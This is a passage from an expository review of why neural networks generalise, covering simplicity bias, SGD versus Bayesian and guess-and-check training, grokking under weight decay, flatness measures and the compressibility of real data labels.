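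Mingard and colleagues found that some test images are much harder than others and that errors on different images are roughly independent. This partly explains the agreement, because if the same few digits are hard for two learners, the same complete labellings will be probable for both. But a similar average error does not guarantee agreement. The neural tangent kernel had a similar average error, 1.69%, yet never produced the functions that made up about a third of the SGD runs.

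The optimiser's settings also affected the error. With Adam, a variant of SGD, the average error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, lowered the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. These differences are large for anyone trying to improve a classifier, but small compared with the 50% error of guessing.

Mingard and colleagues explain the resemblance between SGD and Bayesian sampling by the size of the regions that functions occupy in parameter space. If one function's region is many orders of magnitude larger than another's, SGD will probably reach the larger one first, whatever the details of its path. The argument implies that the resemblance should weaken when the regions differ less in size, and it did when they randomised 20% of the training labels. The average error was then 13.4% for trained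 networks and 5.80% for Bayesian samples. The functions that both methods found still made up 99.3% of the Bayesian samples, but only 24.3% of the SGD runs.

### Training without random batches

Many researchers have attributed good generalisation to the randomness of SGD. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the direction that lowers the error on the whole training set, and this noise might steer training towards better solutions. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed the noise by computing every step from all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images. Their main network was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and about 11 million parameters.

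| Training method (each full-batch row adds to the one above) | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, gentler changes in learning rate | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Limit on the length of the gradient (clipping) | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Penalty on gradients, higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
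| Same penalty, computed on smaller blocks of images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The penalty comes from a theoretical analysis of SGD. With steps of size τ, SGD behaves approximately as if it were minimising

L(θ) + (τ/4) · (average over batches B of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²),

where L is the loss on the whole training set and L_B is the loss on one batch. The second term favours parameters at which no single batch pulls strongly in its own direction. Geiping and colleagues added this term explicitly, using fixed blocks of images in place of random batches. When they added it to SGD as well, accuracy hardly changed (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has this preference.

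The table also shows that little of the original gap of 20 percentage points was due to worse generalisation. Full-batch training with the SGD settings also fitted the training data poorly. Once longer training and clipping had brought its training loss to about the same level as SGD's, the gap was under two points, and the penalty closed it.

All these runs still used random crops and flips of the images. Without any data augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its default settings and 90.07% after retuning. With ten fixed altered copies of each image, full-batch training had no randomness after initialisation and reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD.

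Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation, at least on CIFAR10. The preference they induce seems to help a little, since Geiping and colleagues had to add it back as an explicit penalty to match SGD. Their method still uses gradient descent, so it doesn't show whether good generalisation needs a bias from gradient descent itself.

### Finding solutions by guessing

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks without gradients. Their simplest method, guess and check, repeatedly draws every parameter at random until a network fits all the training examples. They also used a search method that changes the parameters step by step. With few training examples, both methods reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They concluded that the implicit preference for solutions that generalise well does not depend strongly on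 the optimiser. Their explanation, known as the volume hypothesis, is that these solutions take up much more of parameter space than solutions that do not generalise well.

Guessing is practical only for tiny training sets. A random labelling of n examples in two classes gets every label right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in four billion for 32.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the experiment and found a flaw in the comparison. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with 6 filters in its first layer and 16 in its second, and gave it 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method and each distribution of starting weights, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images.

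| Starting weights | Average test accuracy, SGD | Average test accuracy, guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1, as in the original study | 83.6% | 82.8% |
| Standard scaling by the size of each layer | 96.3% | Similar to the row above |

The scale of the weights cannot affect guessing, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number and leaves the predicted class unchanged. The scale does affect SGD. For the usual loss, the gradient on an example is proportional to 1/(1 + eᶻ), where z is the margin by which the correct class leads, so SGD's steps shrink as the margin grows. At z = 1 this factor is 0.27, and at z = 20 it is about two billionths. With large starting weights, the outputs are so large that SGD practically stops once it has fitted the 16 images, even if the boundary between the classes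 runs very close to some of them. The original study therefore compared guessing with SGD that had made little further progress after fitting the images.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted every training image. Further training improved nearly all of them. The solutions SGD tends to find must therefore occupy only a small part of the region that fits the training images, which contradicts a strict reading of the volume hypothesis.

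These accuracies give a rough estimate of how much the architecture and the optimiser each contribute. Guessing the label at random is right half the time. The architecture's bias, with no optimiser, raises accuracy by about 33 percentage points, and well-tuned SGD adds another 13 or 14. In this setting, then, a network can do much better than chance without SGD, although SGD removes nearly four fifths of the errors that remain without it.

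This contribution looks larger than the one in the Bayesian comparison, where SGD was slightly worse than random sampling. The amount of data may explain the difference. Many quite different functions fit 16 training images, so the optimiser can affect the result much more than it can with 10,000. In support of this, Mingard and colleagues found that SGD agreed more closely with the Bayesian posterior as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Peleg and Hein add that the infinite-width approximation may not describe networks of practical size.

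Peleg and Hein then changed the size of the network. SGD generalised better in wider networks, but guessing did not, and the chance that a random network fits the training data stayed the same. The advantage of width therefore comes from SGD, which placed the boundary farther from the training examples in wider networks. This fits with the finding that the marginal-likelihood bound fails to capture the effect of width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width helps guessing too, but they compared networks with similar loss after rescaling the weights. Peleg and Hein show that another reasonable way of rescaling reverses this trend, so they rely on average accuracy instead.

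Adding layers had the opposite effect. Guessing became less accurate, and SGD stayed level or became less accurate too, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. Deeper random networks fit the training data less often, which they suggest is a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. Another possible reason, based on the theorem on very wide ReLU networks in the limit of many layers, is that deep random networks may give every input the same label and so cannot fit examples of two classes. Their training sets for guessing had at most 32 images, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful with more data.

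### Weakening the simplicity bias

Experiments on the optimiser show that much of the useful bias is present in the architecture, but they do not show that simplicity makes it useful. Testing this requires changing the strength of the simplicity bias and seeing whether generalisation changes too. Mingard and colleagues did this in their 2025 Occam's razor study by varying the size of the random weights in tanh networks. They used tanh because the bias of ReLU networks barely responds to the size of these weights.

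They returned to the 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits. Their networks had 10 layers of 40 units each, and they drew the starting weights from a Gaussian whose standard deviation, σ_w, ranged from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1 the prior P(f) resembles that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8 the network is in what physicists call a chaotic regime, and its preference for simple functions is weaker.

They trained networks of both kinds on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no training errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The networks with σ_w = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target, while those with σ_w = 1 most often learned a simpler one. The difference in errors shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds performed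 poorly on very complex targets.

The failure at σ_w = 8 is surprising at first, because these networks still have a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The explanation lies in the number of complex functions:

1. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, since there are 2^K strings of K bits.
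2. Suppose the prior probability of each function falls as 2^(−aK), where a measures the strength of the bias.
3. The probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K is the number of such functions times the probability of each. It is proportional to 2^K · 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).
4. If a = 1, the two factors cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. If a is smaller, complex functions win by sheer numbers. With a = 2/3, a complexity of 120 bits is 2³⁰ times, or about a billion times, as likely as a complexity of 30.

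With a = 2/3, this formula makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, which matches the estimate for σ_w = 8. We can therefore use the formula with a = 2/3 to estimate roughly how a network with σ_w = 8 would generalise.

If a simple target is defined on 128 inputs and 64 of them are used for training, there are C(64, d) functions that fit the training data and make exactly d errors on the other 64 inputs, one for each way to choose the d inputs. We can describe each function as the target plus a list of its d exceptions among all 128 inputs, which takes about log₂ C(128, d) more bits than the target alone. The combined prior probability of these functions, relative to that of the target, is C(64, d) / C(128, d)^a.

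| Errors on the 64 unseen inputs | Number of functions | Combined probability relative to the target, a = 1 | Same, a = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 64 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 million | 0.03 | 18 |
| 11 | 7.4 × 10¹¹ | 0.0003 | 41 |
| 20 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000002 | 8 |

A learner that chooses in proportion to these probabilities makes about 1 error in 64 if a = 1, about 11 if a = 2/3, and 32 with no bias. The calculation idealises complexity and ignores simpler functions that happen to fit, but it shows why a slightly weaker bias leads to many more errors. Each function with many errors is still much less probable than the target, but there are so many of these functions that their combined probability is large. The calculation also shows why the bias doesn't help with a very complex target. Changing some outputs of such a function does not make it more complex,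 so the prior does not favour the target over the altered versions.

Mingard and colleagues tested their explanation by predicting the complexity of the functions that trained networks find. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the measured prior probability by the average chance that the five functions of that complexity closest to the target would fit the training set. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. The predictions matched the main trends in trained networks at both weight scales, for different targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

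Another experiment discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a fixed cap. All learners did best when the cap equalled the complexity of the target function. Raising the cap above that level steadily increased the errors of a learner that sampled uniformly from the functions that fit the training data. It hardly affected the networks with σ_w = 1, because they rarely produced complex functions even without a cap.

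The rank formula for random ReLU networks expresses a similar balance. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports a proof that efficient learning requires a prior of this form.

Mingard and colleagues also looked for the pattern in image data, training fully connected tanh networks with 200 units per layer on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers, both of which push the network further into the chaotic regime. For MNIST, they confirmed that random networks with larger weights compute more complex functions, as measured by the critical sample ratio. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank, as it had with seven-bit functions. But they could not calculate predictions for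 image data, so this test shows only that the patterns are similar and is much weaker than the first.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues acknowledge that they leave several things unexplained. Their method does not account for the effects of tuning or for how networks learn useful features. It covers classification but not the prediction of continuous quantities, and they found no way to make the bias much stronger than it already is. They also allow that SGD may add useful biases of its own. In the 2023 preprint, they wrote that "the full question of why DNNs generalize so well remains open".

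### What else the weight scale changes

The experiment supports a causal role for simplicity only if σ_w affects generalisation through simplicity, but the weight scale also has other effects. In Peleg and Hein's ReLU networks, the scale of the starting weights had no effect on which functions random networks compute, yet it changed the accuracy of SGD by almost 13 percentage points. Large weights in a tanh network could likewise impair training for reasons unrelated to the prior.

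For seven-bit functions, the successful predictions are good evidence against this alternative. Mingard and colleagues calculated them from the prior and the data, without any information about the optimiser, and the predictions matched the trained networks at both weight scales. Results with other optimisers and loss functions were broadly similar. There are no such predictions for MNIST and CIFAR10, so poor training could account for some of the rise in error.

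Even if the prior is responsible, the experiment does not isolate the effect of description length. In the chaotic regime, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs often get different labels. Raising σ_w therefore weakens both the preference for short descriptions and the preference for functions that change little between similar inputs. Separating the two would require targets for which they conflict, such as parity.

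### Short formulas and weight decay

Mingard's thesis also proposes a measure of simplicity derived from the structure of the network. Any yes-or-no function of several bits can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is a list of conditions joined by "or", such as "(x₁ and x₂) or (not x₃)". Each condition joins input bits or their negations by "and". The complexity of a function is the length of its shortest DNF.

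Mingard studies a simplified, discrete version of a fully connected network and proves a one-to-one correspondence between its architectures and DNF formulas. The length of the shortest formula for a function corresponds to the smallest weight norm with which the network can compute it. Preferring small weights therefore means preferring short formulas, whereas in linear regression the preference had no such definite meaning. The prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and the network can learn only those functions from examples.

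A function can have a short program but a long DNF. The function "return the last bit" has a DNF with a single literal, x₇. Parity on seven bits also has a very short program, but its shortest DNF has to list all 64 inputs with an odd number of ones, using seven literals for each, or 448 in total. By this measure parity is extremely complex, and the thesis treats its poor generalisation as a special case. These networks are therefore not biased towards short programs in general.

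In this model, weight decay penalises longer formulas. The formula "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₁ and not x₂)" computes the same function as "x₁" but is four times as long, and its network needs larger weights. Mingard finds that weight decay strengthens the simplicity bias and significantly improves generalisation. The prior already has this bias without weight decay, which is consistent with the random-label study, where networks generalised with every regulariser switched off. However, the proof applies to the discrete model, not to ordinary networks with continuous weights.

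## What networks learn first, and when memorising gives way to generalising

The training experiments described so far compare finished networks. Researchers can also record what a network computes at each stage of training, which shows the order in which it learns the parts of a task and whether some measurable quantity changes when it starts to generalise.

### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues followed up the random-label experiment by asking whether networks memorise real data the same way they memorise noise. They trained MLPs on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR10. For comparison, they replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, or the images with random pixels.

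Arpit and colleagues found evidence that networks don't memorise real data one example at a time, which would make all examples about equally hard. They trained an MLP from 100 random starts, with a single pass over the data each time. It got many of the real images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When the images were random pixels, they differed in difficulty no more than expected by chance. Enlarging the training set also slowed fitting much more for noise than for real data, presumably because a new real image often follows patterns the network has already learned.

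The critical sample ratio measures a network's complexity as the share of inputs for which a small change alters the predicted label. The ratio was much higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data, and it rose during training. When only part of the training set was noise, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted the noise. Well-tuned dropout hindered memorisation of noise without harming generalisation on real data, which suggests that memorising and generalising are at least partly separate.

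### Linear functions and simple statistics

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks with the simplest classifiers in common use, linear ones. Their measure uses mutual information, I(F; Y), which is the number of bits that the network's answer F gives about the true label Y. If L is the answer of a linear classifier, then

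I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier accounts for. The second term is what F still reveals about the label to someone who already knows L.

In one experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network, without explicit regularisation, to separate the first five classes of CIFAR10 from the last five. When the network first performed as well as the best linear classifier, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of its performance. A random classifier of equal accuracy would have accounted for only 31%, so the network had learned something close to a linear function. It later improved in ways that no linear classifier could explain, but it kept what it had learned first, even when trained to zero training error. They caution that the network's boundary between the classes may be complex even in the first phase, since two classifiers can agree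 on nearly all real images and differ elsewhere.

Refinetti and colleagues (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, define simplicity by the statistics of the data instead of the function the network learns. Each class of images has low-order statistics, such as its average image and the correlations between pairs of pixels, and higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once. They found that networks first classify images by the low-order statistics and use the higher-order ones only later. Nora Belrose and colleagues supported this in 2024 with artificial images that matched a real class only in its low-order statistics. Networks classified these images well early in training but poorly later. When the researchers edited real images to have the low-order statistics of another class, networks early in training assigned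 them to that class.

### Whether the measures agree

On images, all these measures rise together during training, as does the frequency of the components learned in the kernel limit. They are still different measures, and they can rank the same functions in opposite orders. Consider two functions of seven bits:

- "Are most of the bits 1?" is a linear classifier. On average, about 2.2 of the seven possible single-bit changes to an input reverse the answer.
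- "Do the first two bits differ?" is beyond any linear classifier, but exactly 2 of the seven changes reverse the answer.

The first function is simpler when measured by linearity, and the second when measured by sensitivity. Low-order statistics give a third measure. If two classes have the same average but one is more spread out, pairwise statistics separate them, while no linear classifier can do it well.

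*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) proposes a measure derived from training time, called leap complexity. Suppose the inputs are d numbers, each −1 or 1, and the target depends on only three of them. If the target is the parity function x₁x₂x₃, a network gets no useful signal from any one or two of the three inputs, so it has to find all three at once, a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a longer formula but is easier to learn by this measure, because the network can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃, and the largest leap is 1. The paper conjectures that training time grows as a power of d, with a higher power for larger leaps, and proves a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions.

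Nakkiran and colleagues accept that the right measure of complexity may depend on the algorithm, the starting weights and the architecture. The order of learning may also reflect how common a pattern is. Gradient descent tends to learn first whatever explains most of the variation in the labels, and in natural data the simplest pattern often explains the most.

A network that learns a simple function first can still end up with a complex one. In one of Nakkiran and colleagues' illustrations, points in a disc are labelled by which side of a sine curve they fall on, except that 10% of the labels are wrong. The network's boundary is almost straight at first, then bends to follow the curve, and finally twists around individual wrong labels. The final function still contains the pattern learned earlier. Since a linear classifier generalises well, keeping it explains part of the final accuracy,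 but not the part that comes from later learning. Even if the final function were simple, that would not show that simplicity caused the good generalisation.

### Grokking: memorising first

On some tasks a network memorises the training data early and generalises only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. A standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The inputs are two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 97, the answer for 60 and 50 is 13. There are 97² = 9,409 possible pairs. The network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs don't show that 60 is next to 61.

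In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned addition with p = 113, and found that it was using trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k.
2. It combines the coordinates through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine. This gives the position of a + b. Going past a full turn leads back to the start of the circle, which takes care of the remainder.
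3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the correct answer.

With k = 1, the answer next to the correct one scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's score of 1. Different values of k favour different wrong answers, so the network adds up the scores for several of them. Nanda and colleagues found that this algorithm developed gradually while test accuracy was still poor, and that accuracy jumped when the network also lost what it had memorised.

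The leading account of the delay, which Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed in 2023, is based on how large the weights must be for each solution. Memorising needs larger weights as the training set grows, because the network has to store every pair. The trigonometric algorithm needs the same weights for 1,000 pairs as for 5,000. Gradient descent finds the memorising solution first because it is easier to reach. Weight decay then keeps shrinking the weights, which moves the network towards the algorithm. Varma and colleagues inferred that with few enough examples, memorising should need smaller weights than the algorithm. They confirmed that a network that had grokked could return to memorising when they continued its training on a smaller set.

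### Why the delay can be so long

The earlier linear model with two parameters and one training example, (1, 2) with label 5, shows how weight decay produces a delay. Suppose the true rule has weights (1, 2) and training starts at (2, −1). As before, gradient descent soon arrives near (3, 1), which fits the example but is wrong on most other inputs. The remaining error lies along (2, −1), a direction that has no effect on the training output, so only weight decay can remove it. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.01, each step removes a thousandth of what remains, so halving the error takes about 700 steps. If training starts at zero, this error is absent and there is no delay.

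In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that overparameterised linear regression with weight decay can go through the same stages: it fits the training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and finally reaches an arbitrarily small error there. They also show that different settings can lengthen or eliminate the delay.

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for networks. Once the training data exert little pull, a weight decay of λ with a step size of η shrinks the sum of squared weights, V, by a factor of about e^(−2ηλ) per step. Going from the value at memorisation to the value after grokking therefore takes about ln(V_before/V_after)/(2ηλ) steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep of weight decay with p = 97, η = 0.001 and ten runs per setting. The last two columns below follow from its averages:

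| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Steps until grokking | Delay after memorising | Delay by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 each | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

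The formula is approximately right wherever grokking is reliable. At a weight decay of 0.1, V fell from about 13,400 to 1,900, as one would expect if the general solution incurs a smaller weight penalty. Networks with too little weight decay kept their memorised solution throughout the experiment, while too much weight decay interferes with fitting even the training data.

### When grokking appears and when it does not

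Other experiments find the same broad pattern. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on modular addition and multiplication together. They generalised on addition after about 13,000 steps with a weight decay of 1.0, after about 98,000 with 0.1, and never without weight decay. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained a network with only 12,000 parameters on addition with p = 10. It grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% with a weight decay of 0.01, 90% with 0.1 and none with 1.0.

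The useful range of weight decay varies a lot between set-ups. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), with p = 31, every run with a value between 0.0001 and 0.003 grokked, but at 0.01 the networks could not fit the training set. In the sweep with p = 97, 0.01 was too weak.

The amount of data matters at least as much. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that grokked. According to this fit, doubling the share of the data used for training divides the time to grokking by about 4, while doubling the weight decay divides it by about 1.6. The fit accounts for 73% of the variation and leaves out runs that never grokked.

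*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) concludes that weight decay governs both whether and when grokking occurs. The claim about whether it occurs is too strong as a general rule, since a fifth of the 12,000-parameter networks grokked without weight decay. In the solvable model of *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), weight decay affects the delay and the final accuracy but not whether grokking occurs. Weight decay may also help networks keep generalising after they grok. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), an MLP grokked without weight decay and later lost its ability to generalise, whereas the same MLP with a weight decay of 0.01 kept it.

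*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) gives a rival explanation for why weight decay helps. A network that classifies every training example correctly can lower the usual loss further just by scaling up its outputs, which leaves its predictions unchanged. The paper argues that weight decay mainly prevents this scaling and the rounding errors that follow. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct answer leads by a margin z of about 17, 1 + e^(−z) rounds to exactly 1. The gradient for that example becomes zero, and the network stops learning from it. On this account, some networks without weight decay fail to grok because they have stopped learning, rather than because they lack a pressure towards the solution with smaller weights. The paper also introduces a training method that blocks the scaling directly, and networks trained with it generalise without the usual delay.

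The size of the weights may not be the right measure of simplicity either. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) notes that penalties favouring sparse or low-rank weights also produce delayed generalisation. There is good evidence that a preference for simpler solutions can turn a memorising network into a generalising one, but this happens with several kinds of simplicity.

### Flat minima and the rescaling objection

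If generalising solutions are simpler, it might be possible to recognise them without test data. The best-known proposal is to measure their flatness. A solution is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise the training loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flat solutions take fewer bits to describe because their parameters can be specified less precisely. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues linked the worse generalisation of large-batch training to sharper solutions.

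In the same year, Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised an objection that applies to any network with ReLU units. Take the network f(x) = w₂ · max(w₁x, 0) and one training example with input 1 and label 1. The squared error near a solution is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error. But the greatest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second. We can make the solution as sharp as we like without changing the function by multiplying w₁ by a larger factor and dividing w₂ by the same factor.

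The objection shows that raw sharpness cannot be a property of the function. It does not exclude that sharpness predicts test error among the solutions that training actually finds, because SGD does not rescale layers in this arbitrary way. One remedy is adaptive sharpness, which changes each parameter in proportion to its size and gives the same value at both settings. (The learning coefficient is unaffected by such rescaling too.)

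### Effective degree

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, avoid the problem by measuring the function itself. They pick two inputs, such as two photographs, and blend one gradually into the other. They record the network's output along the way and fit it with a sum of standard polynomials of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂, … The effective degree is

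Σₖ |cₖ| · k,

averaged over many pairs. If the output changes in a straight line with c₁ = 0.5, the effective degree is 0.5. A ripple of degree 6 with a coefficient of only 0.2 raises it to 1.7. A normalised version divides by the sum of the |cₖ|.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight decay, three times each. Of the measures compared, effective degree had the strongest correlation with the generalisation gap. Both kinds of sharpness correlated less strongly, and weight size correlated negatively. For fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, effective degree again correlated positively with the gap, but sharper models had smaller gaps, the reverse of what the flatness hypothesis predicts.

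These correlations are probably somewhat stronger than they would be in use, because the researchers computed several variants of each measure and reported the best one. They did the same for sharpness. Changing the learning rate could also affect both the effective degree and the gap without one causing the other.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Zhang, Li and colleagues penalised effective degree during training. The accuracy of a small vision transformer on CIFAR10 rose from 87.8% to 90.8%. On ImageNet, the gain was 1.4 points with one training recipe and 0.6 with a stronger one. The version of the penalty that gained 3 points on CIFAR10 also used the correct labels at the two ends of each path, but accuracy was still 90.0% without them. Replacing the real images at the ends with random pixels removed the gain, so the benefit seems to come from simplicity near real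 data.

The penalty does not make a network rely on the right simple feature. In one test, each input joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR10 photograph, and either half was enough to determine the label. Both the ordinary and the penalised network relied on the digit. When the digit was randomised, the accuracy of both fell to about 48%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Effective degree also tracks grokking. In a transformer trained on modular division, it rose during memorisation, peaked at about the time the loss on held-out pairs dropped, and then declined. This fits the idea that the general solution is simpler than the memorised one. It also shows that complexity does not always rise throughout training, although the experiments on images might suggest that it does. The network had no weight decay, and its function became simpler even though the size of its weights, the measure used in the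 leading account of grokking, increased throughout training.

### People and networks that stop at the simple rule

A simplicity bias can also keep a learner from fitting data that it has seen many times. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort drawings of insects into good and bad. The wings, body pattern and antennae each came in two versions, making eight kinds of insect. One feature gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two. The researchers told participants the correct answer after each of 240 trials. For each participant, they also trained a small network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of trials.

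When the exceptions were mixed in at a constant rate, people got only 44% of them right in the first of five blocks, worse than guessing, because they were applying the simple rule to them. The networks' accuracy on exceptions fell below chance too. The order of the trials strongly affected how many learners got past the rule by the final test:

| Exceptions during training | People: rule only | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule only | Networks: rule and exceptions |
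|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share | 30% | 44% | 40% | 41% |
| Rising share | 22% | 65% | 19% | 51% |
| Falling share | 57% | 19% | 58% | 29% |

This resemblance arises partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random errors to match the average human learning curves. But as the share of exceptions rose, the networks got slightly worse on the insects that follow the rule, whereas people improved on those as well.

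Rubruck and colleagues think that learning the rule compresses a learner's internal representation, so that it no longer distinguishes the features the rule ignores. In a second experiment, 1,027 people first practised either a rule about one feature or a rule that combined two. A rising share of exceptions then helped the one-feature group more. The percentage who mastered the exceptions by the last block rose from 42% to 79% in that group, and from 51% to 73% in the two-feature group. Networks behaved similarly, but not when the researchers froze their hidden layers, which prevents practice from compressing the representation. The evidence of compression in people is indirect and comes from reaction times.

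Both experiments tested people on the same eight insects they had trained on, so they measured learning, not generalisation. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested generalisation in an earlier experiment with 87 people, reported in *From simple to complex*. As they learned, both the people and small networks moved from low-sensitivity rules to higher-sensitivity ones. The researchers then hid one feature of each insect and asked people to judge it. Among the 20 participants who had mastered a task that allowed several simple rules, those who had relied more on a feature during learning also relied more on it for these new cases. Their early, simple rule still predicted how they generalised, even though they had since learned a more complex one.

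## How simple real data are when measured

The experiments so far test learners. The two-part explanation also says that the target functions in real problems are simple, which experiments on networks alone cannot establish. Classical theory doesn't establish it either. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that its theorems bound overfitting, but that whether a class of functions contains a good one for the task is still an informal judgement about the domain. Measuring data can replace some of this judgement with evidence.

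### Bounding the complexity of labels

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiments that Wilson cites as evidence that a preference for compressible functions suits real data. The main method uses a trained network to compress labels.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. Listing the labels takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, per image. If both also have a network that gives each possible label a probability, the sender can use arithmetic coding, which uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a label with probability p. If the network gave the correct label a probability of 90%, sending it takes 0.15 bits, compared with 6.6 bits if the network gave it 1%, so more accurate predictions make the message shorter.

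The receiver also needs the network, so its description counts towards the total. For labels Y and inputs X,

K(Y|X) ≤ Σᵢ log₂(1/p(yᵢ|xᵢ)) + K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c.

Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that prints the labels given the inputs, K(p) is the length of the network's description, and c is a small constant. Without K(p), a network that had memorised random labels would seem to compress them to nothing.

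Goldblum and colleagues measured the code for the architecture and the decoder at about 2.5 kilobytes. The other two costs in this example are assumptions for illustration:

| Part of the message | Bits |
|---|---|
| Labels, at an assumed average of 1.2 bits per image | 60,000 |
| Compressed parameters (assumed) | 10,000 |
| Code for the architecture and decoder | 20,000 |
| Total | 90,000 |
| Listing the labels directly | 166,000 |

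Fewer than one in 2^76,000 of the possible labellings have a description this short. The saving depends on the number of images, because the network takes 30,000 bits to describe however many labels it predicts. With these figures, the network would take more bits to describe than it saves if there were fewer than about 14,000 images.

Goldblum and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 using small convolutional networks, and to a range of tables from a public repository using MLPs. For both image sets and most of the tables, the labels compressed to well below the number of bits needed to list them. For the tables, they first discarded examples until every class was equally common. Otherwise, if 90% of flights were on time, the labels would compress to less than half a bit each without any learning.

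The same inequality gives a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Almost all random labellings are incompressible, so no classifier with a short description can predict one much better than guessing.

### Text, speech and an image network on tables

Goldblum and colleagues also compressed unlabelled data with bzip2, a standard file-compression program. A collection of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, including the decompression program, and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes. After random shuffling, they compressed to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. Shuffling changes only the order of the data, so the difference in size is due to structure in that order. By this measure the text has a lot of such structure and the speech much less, although a compressor designed for sound might find more in the speech.

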